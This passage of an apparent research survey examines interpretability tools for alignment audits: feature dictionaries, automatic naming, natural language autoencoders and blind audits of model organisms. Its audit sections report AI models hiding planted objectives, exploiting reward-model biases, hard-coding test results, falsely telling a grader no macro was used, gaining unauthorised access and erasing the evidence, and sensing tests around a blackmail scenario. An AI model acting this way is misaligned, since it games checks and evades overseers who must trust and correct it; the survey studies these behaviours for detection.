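Here $z_t$ is the activation for the position after $t$ moves. If the activations at one step are (2, 1) for the chosen line and (1, 3) for the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition but (0, 1) does not. Many directions can satisfy a limited set of conditions by accident, so Schut and colleagues also favoured sparse directions and filtered the results.

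The researchers filtered candidate concepts for teachability by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed each concept. They kept a concept only if this training helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions that strongly expressed it. They also filtered for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than activations from human games could.

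Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, practice or somewhat easier positions could explain part of the improvement.

The researchers could teach a concept without first putting it into words, because the positions and moves served as the explanation. This is one way to convey a variable that people have no name for, which is the hardest case for an NLA. It worked partly because chess provides clear examples and grandmasters are very good at learning from them. A language model's concept might be much harder to teach this way if people could not tell which of the model's answers were correct.

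### Variables that have not affected anything yet

In all of this work, researchers began with something they had already noticed, such as a rhyme, a misreported number, a change after training or, in the language-switching case, replies in Russian. Researchers won't trace a behaviour that nobody recognises as odd, such as a false answer that looks correct to every reader.

A variable can also be present without affecting the output. Suppose a model represents the user as a child, but the user has asked only about the weather. If the answer would be the same for an adult, the gradient with respect to this variable could be zero at every word, and an attribution graph would leave the variable out however strongly the model represented it. Researchers could instead trace the answer to a question where the user's age matters, but they would first have to suspect that the model represented age.

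Comparing models before and after training is less restricted, because a feature's strength can change even on inputs where the output stays the same. But it does not help when both models represent a variable equally, or when there is no suitable earlier version.

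## Which of millions of features deserve a look?

Working backward from behaviour finds only the features behind something researchers have already noticed. To find others, they would have to search the whole dictionary, and dictionaries are now far too large for people to read. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from Anthropic. Many of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

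| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The dictionary used to build the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, published a year later, was similar in size, with 30 million features. Even dictionaries this large are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest of its three dictionaries had features for only about 60% of them.

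### Automatic names and their scores

Nobody can read through millions of features, so language models label them. Bills and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made it cheap enough for large dictionaries. They run the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. Llama 3.1 70B then reads 40 excerpts that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation.

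A good explanation should predict where the feature is active in other text. Bills and colleagues tested this by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the explanation to predict a neuron's activation at every token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. For 81 explanations that people had also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

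Money is no longer the main obstacle to naming every feature. With Llama 70B as the judge, fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features, while simulating one token at a time costs $18,700. At those rates, 10 million features would cost about $68,000 with fuzzing or $1.9 million with simulation. EleutherAI, the research group that did most of this work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

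The names are less reliable than their scores suggest. Suppose a judge tests a name on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. If it accepts 80 of the active excerpts and 10 of the inactive ones, it is right 85% of the time. But Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a million ordinary excerpts would include at most 100 active ones. At the same rates, the judge would accept at most 80 active excerpts and about 100,000 inactive ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad explanations create an illusion of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are rarer and more specific.

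Naming methods also favour features that respond to particular words. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on a longer context. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer naming method, uses a judge model to filter out poor features. The judge has instructions to be wary of vague names such as "things" or "important words", to give no credit to names that describe only the topic of a sentence, and to look for evidence close to the marked words. These rules should produce cleaner names, but they could remove a feature that represents whose turn it is in a game or whether a character is lying, because the evidence for it may be several paragraphs before the marked words.

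### A hundred thousand false leads

Suppose that a dictionary has 10 million features, and that 1,000 of them would change how researchers judge the model. A language model reads all the names and flags 95% of the relevant features and 1% of the irrelevant ones. The number of flagged features is

$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}000 = 950 + 99{,}990 = 100{,}940$$

Only 950 of the roughly 101,000 flagged features, or 0.94%, are relevant. Spending one minute on each flagged feature would take 1,682 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. For half of the flagged features to be relevant, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in every 10,500 irrelevant features.

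A second filter with the same error rates would leave about 900 relevant features and 1,000 irrelevant ones, but only if the two filters make independent mistakes. Two language models that read the same misleading name will probably both misjudge the feature. A second filter that uses different evidence, such as the effect of steering with the feature, should help more.

Researchers can also save time by grouping features with similar directions. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a San Francisco feature that split into 11 narrower features in the largest dictionary, and a researcher could reject all 11 together.

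Checking what the filter has missed is harder. Researchers could read a random sample of the features it did not flag, but finding no relevant ones in a sample of 300 would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the 9.9 million are relevant, which could still be as many as 99,000 features. In the example, the filter misses 50, so a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none of them.

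### What each ranking would miss

Researchers can examine only a small part of a dictionary, so they need to rank its features. Suppose a model tracks whether anyone will read its work, and this changes its behaviour only in very unusual circumstances. The dictionary has a feature for this variable, but its automatically generated name is "mentions of log files". The table compares it with three other invented features.

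| Name | Average effect on outputs (0 to 1) | Increase after the latest training | Active tokens per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in crime novels | 0.001 | 0% | 200 |
| Start of a numbered list | 0.2 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Medical vocabulary | 0.05 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Mentions of log files | 0.000001 | 0% | 1 |

A keyword search for "deception" returns the feature for crime novels. Ranking by effect puts features for numbered lists first, and comparing the model before and after training puts features for medical vocabulary first. Only a ranking by rarity would rank the log file feature highly, along with many useless features.

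Searching feature names by keyword is quick, but researchers have to decide what to search for, as they do with probes. Someone investigating harmful behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 would probably not have searched for "native speaker of Russian". Even the right keyword can give misleading results. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, deception and power-seeking, but they caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

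Ranking features by their effect on a particular output works well for explaining that output. For example, when Claude 3 Sonnet completed a sentence about the feelings of a man who had just said he wanted to be alone, the two features that contributed most to "sad" were one that represented a wish to be alone and one that represented sadness.

But averaging the same ranking over many conversations hides variables that matter only in rare situations. If a complete change to the reply counts as 1, a feature that has this effect in one conversation out of a million has an average effect of 0.000001, which is 10,000 times smaller than that of a feature that changes every reply by 0.01. Ranking by the largest effect instead of the average would help only if the sample included the rare situation, and a sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

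Researchers can avoid waiting for a rare situation by switching each feature on artificially. The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to an explanation rises after it is given text generated with the feature switched on. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can force the same output every time and make any feature look easy to explain. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so discarding features whose activating texts are hard to explain could remove some with clear effects. But a variable like the colour of an Othello disc has different effects in different positions, so switching it on during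 an ordinary conversation may reveal little.

**Differences between contexts.** Researchers can rank features by how much more active they are in one set of conversations than in another, for example when users mention monitoring and when they don't. Someone has to choose the two sets, and a feature that is equally active in both will not rank high, just as in comparisons of a model before and after training.

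**Rarity.** A feature's rarity depends heavily on the text researchers use to measure it. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 dictionary with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. About 30% of the features were active at most 200 times, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%, so most of the features that had seemed dead were active on different text.

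Rare features are also harder to name, because there may not be 40 examples to read. The rarest variables may not have a feature. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, chemical elements common in the training text nearly always had a feature, but those rarely or never mentioned did not. This pattern suggests that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

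**Review by agents.** A language-model agent can read examples, follow up on odd ones and run experiments, so it doesn't need a fixed list of keywords. At 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature, reading the examples for 10 million features would take almost 13 billion tokens, so an agent will usually start from one of the other rankings and miss the features that ranking misses. It can also miss what several features have in common. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for separate biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

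### Reference feature atlases

Comparing two models shows where they differ, but not which of them is unusual. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes comparing each new model with a panel of several others. The atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 features that the panel shares, so researchers have to name these features only once. One encoder takes the activations of all the panel models on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths, $z$. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from $z$.

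To add a new model, they run it on the same text as the panel and fit a table of weights, $D$, that rebuilds its activation $h$ from $z$ as well as possible. They then train a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the remainder:

$$r = h - Dz$$

If the panel explains most of what is ordinary about the new model, the features learned from $r$ should point to what is unusual. Wu and Che's second dictionary, trained on ordinary text, had 2,939 live features for Mistral 7B and 6,723 for Qwen2.5 7B, which are long lists but much shorter than a full dictionary.

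They tested the method on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas from every model except Mistral and another from every model except Qwen. They then trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles. For each objective, they collected answers to prompts that brought it out and to ordinary prompts. They trained a dictionary on the remainders from these answers and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the objective appeared.

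A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. In the Mistral runs, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder. Wu and Che did not train these alternatives for Qwen. When they suppressed the top six features of the second dictionary during generation, the share of answers expressing the objective fell from 100% to zero, although they note that such interventions can make answers generic.

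The atlas's practical advantage may be smaller than the ranks suggest, since a researcher who read the top 20 or so features would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods. Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of training text. In the dessert test, the atlas's second dictionary learned from about 17,000 activations, 59% of them from answers to prompts that brought out the objective. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, where the objective was presumably much rarer. Wu and Che also knew which prompts would reveal the objective, whereas an auditor looking for an unanticipated variable would not.

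A feature in the remainder may not be new, either. It could represent something that every model has and the atlas failed to learn. The atlases left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even for models in their own panels, compared with 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when the panel excluded them. Conversely, a worrying variable shared by the whole panel will look normal. Wu and Che acknowledge this problem, which could matter a great deal if developers train their models on similar data.

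Wu and Che also used the method to look for differences that nobody had planted. In Qwen, the remainder contained a group of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. When they suppressed these features, the share of Qwen's answers on social issues that stressed law and order fell from 100% to 42%, while 100 answers on subjects such as cooking and mathematics were essentially unaffected. This is good evidence that the features influence political answers. But they had selected political conversations beforehand, and they point out that a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have treated the same features as ordinary.

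### Too many tokens to describe

Natural language autoencoders replace the long list of features with a large volume of text. Each activation's description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens. That is roughly the practical limit, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. A language model could search or summarise the descriptions, but it would also find many false claims. If just 0.5% of the 10,000 descriptions mentioned deception by mistake, there would be 50 false alarms.

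The alternative is to describe a sample. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description did. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, this method found less suspicion than the model had expressed in its replies. The researchers think the sample was too small, because each reply was several thousand tokens long and the model stated its suspicion in only a small part of it.

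A small random sample of tokens can easily miss a variable. If 20 tokens in a reply of 5,000 reveal the variable, a random sample of 50 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require sampling about 700 tokens, and therefore generating 350,000 tokens of description. Even that may not be enough, because in the blackmail test, the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own statement of suspicion did not mention it.

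Sparse autoencoders and probes take much less compute than an NLA to run on every token, so researchers could use them to choose which tokens to run the NLA on. But if a variable has no feature in the dictionary and no trained probe, researchers would have no reason to run the NLA on the tokens where it appears.

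## Do the methods find what is hidden in a model under audit?

A blind audit shows what a search method misses. One team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Researchers call a model trained this way a "model organism".

### A model that exploits its scorer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The example involves reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A language model with information about systematic errors in these scores could exploit them.

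The model organism is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. In the first, it read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were said to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and replies lower if they advised users to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

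The auditors had to find the motive that connects these habits. Chocolate in an omelette recipe is easy to notice, but it is harder to discover that the model adds it because it believes reward models like chocolate. There is good evidence that such a motive exists. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and left five biases out of the second stage. After that stage, the model also acted more often on those five, which it had only read about, and dozens of separate habits would not explain that increase.

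*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the original model found its objective. Interpretability tools helped auditors in these early experiments, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The result is therefore a less impressive test of reading activations, because the planted documents contain the answer explicitly.

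Prompting alone revealed a little. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples contained information about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% did. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama version after it was fully trained to resist questioning.

### Agents as auditors

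A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Language-model agents can start afresh as often as needed, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues describe an agent they built that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs and often became fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

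Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the planted documents, but they failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents, or that it may learn only concepts that its training data mentions often and directly. Either would seriously limit its use for finding unanticipated variables, because researchers wouldn't know which documents to include.

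The Llama version gives a more hopeful result. Sheshadri and colleagues used a published autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents, and examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active on the planted documents and whenever the model acted on a bias, whether it was giving a country's population for no reason, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning would probably have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew about the planted motive, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

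### Repeating the audit with descriptions

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an NLA. They trained both the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder only on general data, without the planted documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original study. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the odd habits; its report had to establish that the model had knowledge of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

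According to Anthropic's summary, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the habit as an example of known reward-model biases, whereas the sparse autoencoder revealed only individual biases.

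An NLA starts as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the planted documents. The idea of reward-model bias might therefore have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation, as has happened with other methods that read activations. However, NLAs trained on a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The choice of layer should have mattered less if the verbalizer's weights were enough to produce the idea, so the activation probably contributed something too.

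The choice of layer also affects how to interpret the win rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier finding like this to guide them, and in this case could reasonably have chosen a layer where they would have missed the motive.

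Agents that could search only the first-stage training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the second stage and mostly searched there, and the NLA did help them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in any setting, so its main contribution was helping agents connect them.

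*Diff Mining* (2026) also picks up many of the habits with a simpler method, which compares a model's scores for possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. For the reward-bias model, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. They also included "AI", which *Diff Mining* presents as a sign of the overall theme. This is a weak clue, since "AI" could point to many things besides reward models. The method needs a version of the model from before the trait was planted.

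### Secret words and a half-finished sentence

In other audits, the planted secret is much simpler, such as the hidden words that activation oracles had to name. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a search for such a word with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a probability for each possible next token. The probability of the secret word "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

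In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared such internal methods with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They tested three kinds of secret: a word, an instruction hidden in encoded text, and the user's gender. In each case, a small language model acted as the auditor and used the output of one method to guess the secret.

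The best method for finding the hidden instructions and the user's gender was to start the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence, which requires no access to activations. This and a similar method that had the model complete the user's message succeeded more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations then. All the methods did badly on secret words when the auditor asked directly.

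Karvonen and colleagues gave activation oracles the same tasks. The oracles did better on secret words, and they identified 59% of the hidden instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. They also did better than the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. This is a good result for a method that needs only one question, although the researchers wrote two versions of each question and used validation prompts to choose the better one.

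These tests measure something narrower than discovery, because Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. For gender, the auditor had only two options.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* uses a much wider range of planted traits. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety. They trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B using either documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. The four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models.

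An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent could chat with the model in every run.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
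| Finishing a reply that has already begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of test conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second language model wrote varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than chat alone. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the average success rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

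The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. In the easiest group, chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's list included features for AI governance and regulation, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped here, probably because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all read activations from 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that depends on the user's employer may not affect those activations. Having the model write user messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

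Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have done better, so the low scores for internal tools are partly due to the agent.

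### What the descriptions suggested in Claude models

In real models, nobody knows the right answer, so the evidence has to come from other checks. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a training conversation in which the model had to complete a task without macros. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a presumed grader, which the model's output never mentioned, and presented the false line as a trick to mislead that grader.

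Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false. The NLA added the idea that the line was aimed at a grader, which is harder to check. The researchers studied the same kind of reasoning in a simpler case with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one without the formula. It never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did.

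They then made a steering vector as in their rhyme experiment, this time by replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions. Adding this vector at a single token of the system prompt made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edited descriptions described a penalty for even numbers but did not include an instruction to answer with an odd one, so the vector seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. This supports the description of Opus 4.6 but only indirectly supports the claim about Mythos Preview, because the models are different and the system prompt for Opus 4.6 contained the reward formula. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur through the public version of the model.

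*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* mentions two further cases. In the first, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it should not have had, then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The removal is documented, but the motive is again inferred from the NLA's descriptions. In the second case, from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find conversations in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. The paper describes this finding in a single sentence and cites no independent check of it.

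The best-supported finding from a real audit is still the one about the model that answered English prompts in Russian, because researchers later found the faulty training data that the descriptions had led them to suspect. For the misreported tool result, researchers used attribution graphs as a different kind of check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to investigate why Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as an answer when its own working gave 24. They already suspected that it had memorised a problem with the wrong answer, so the NLA supported an existing hypothesis, and they report that its descriptions helped trace the behaviour to the training data.

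### From planted traits to real ones

Planted traits may be unusually easy to find, because brief training on a narrow subject can leave a strong trace throughout a model's activations. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models for secret words and user gender without any unrelated conversations, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret words. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated examples. A trait that develops gradually over long training might leave a much fainter trace.

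Most planted traits are also easy to put into words, since somebody had to describe them to plant them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training. The reward-bias model was trained on many documents about the concept that the NLA later named. A real model that learned to exploit its scorer through trial and error might have no such concept, or at least no phrase for it.

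In some ways, though, these tests are harder than real audits. Researchers train many model organisms to withstand questioning, whereas a real variable may not be concealed at all. For example, the model that assumed a user was Russian replied in the wrong language, which anyone could see. Success rates on planted traits therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on success rates for real ones.

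Auditors in these games also know that there is something to find, so they can keep looking until they find it, and the score usually does not penalise wrong guesses, such as the other nine in *AuditBench*. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included models with nothing to find. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag the two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, so this test was easier than most of the others.

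An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret at these success rates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that one run would find it 15% of the time if it did. After a run that finds nothing, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

Twenty independent failures would reduce it to about 0.4%, but runs that use the same tools are not independent. If the NLA reads a layer where the motive does not appear, all twenty runs could miss it for the same reason.

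## How is a surfaced candidate tested as a belief?

Auditors can check a candidate against a known answer only when the trait was planted in the model. If the description of an activation in an ordinary model mentions fire, the model may be processing a novel in which a house burns down, answering a question about fire safety, or responding to a real alarm. The word fits all three cases, but only the alarm is a reason to believe there is a fire.

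### Information, use and belief

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why a list of active concepts cannot show what a model believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a full statement, such as "the building is on fire", could be something the model believes, supposes for the sake of argument, or has as a goal. "Belief" is used loosely here and does not require a mind. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another.

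The weakest claim about a candidate is that the activation contains information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this to the way smoke carries information about fire, and links it to probing. To support the claim, researchers need a probe that predicts the variable on new texts better than simple properties of the input do.

That the model uses the information is a stronger claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that the system must use the information for a particular task. Evidence for this has to come from an intervention in which changing the activation changes the model's behaviour as the variable predicts.

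A model can use a representation of fire to continue a novel without believing that anything is burning. To show that it believes a fire is real, researchers need cases that vary separately whether the text is about fire, whether there is a fire, and whether the model has evidence of one.

| Text | The topic is fire | There is a fire | The model should take there to be a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel in which a house burns down | yes | no | no |
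| A question about what to do in a fire | yes | no | no |
| A genuine alarm | yes | yes | yes |
| A convincing false alarm | yes | no | yes |
| A user insists there is a fire, but reliable sensors show none | yes | no | no |

A probe trained only on novels and genuine alarms could be tracking either of the last two columns. The false-alarm case distinguishes them, because a direction that tracks the model's belief should give the same reading there as for a genuine alarm. The insistent-user case tests whether the probe tracks the model's view or someone else's. The CCS probes made this error when they tracked Alice's opinion instead of the model's.

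Harding also requires that a representation can be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* rejects this as a general requirement, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain why a system fails. The requirement still seems a good test for beliefs, since a direction that stayed correct whenever the model was misled would be tracking something other than the model's own view.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across negations and rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy is not enough, because on any dataset with settled answers "true" coincides with properties like "true and easy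 to verify online". In earlier work, they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a test of truth probes, and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is not enough either, as the failures of CCS showed.

### What a name makes possible

Researchers can write labelled examples of a variable, train a probe for it and make predictions about new inputs only after a discovery method has named it. For example, researchers claimed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took a user writing in English to be a native Russian speaker. They supported the claim by finding the faulty training data. They could also have tested it with the steps below, and checked any feature involved against other random seeds and an untrained network.

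1. Collect English messages by native speakers of Russian and of English on the same subjects, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If it does no better than chance on new writers, there is no evidence of the information at that layer.
2. Run the probe on messages about Moscow and Tolstoy by native speakers of English. If the readings are just as high, the probe has found a topic instead of a fact about the user.
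3. Add a sentence such as "I grew up speaking Russian" or "English is my only language" to the same message, in several wordings. The readings should follow these statements even when they are false, because the model has no way of knowing that. If they don't, the probe is probably tracking the writer's style and not what the model has concluded.
4. Use the readings from before the reply to predict which new conversations will end in Russian. If they predict no better than a person or model who reads only the text, they add nothing to the case.
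5. Subtract the probe's direction and count the Russian replies. If they are no rarer than after subtracting a random direction of the same length, this counts against the claim that the model uses the information, unless it keeps a second copy elsewhere.
6. Add the direction in conversations with native speakers of English, and look for effects besides the language of the reply. A model that takes the user to be Russian might also explain an English idiom or choose Russian examples. If only the language changes, the direction more likely means "answer in Russian".

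The last step matters because a belief can affect many kinds of behaviour depending on the task, while a direction that always has the same effect looks more like an instruction.

### Does the model suspect a test?

The most thorough attempt to test a candidate as a belief concerns evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and the reasons it gave did not mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

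Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. For each transcript, a language model graded whether any of the NLA's descriptions of 50 random tokens referred to a test of the model. The grader had to count "this is a safety evaluation context" but not a mention of the format of an Indian chemistry exam. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. A separate grader recorded whether the model had voiced suspicion in its replies.

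The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use. The measure flagged two (4%) of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test.

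Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had probably picked up the topic rather than a belief that the model was being evaluated. With only two cases out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may be no different from ordinary use.

The researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. They added this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle layer. In all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even for the exam question sets MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never voiced suspicion. They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from the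 original audit. In six, the model had shown almost no suspicion to begin with. In the other three, both the NLA measure and voiced suspicion fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the vector.

This is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because the vector changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA might only be describing a concept that the researchers added. The fall in voiced suspicion strengthens the evidence by showing that the same vector also affects the model's output.

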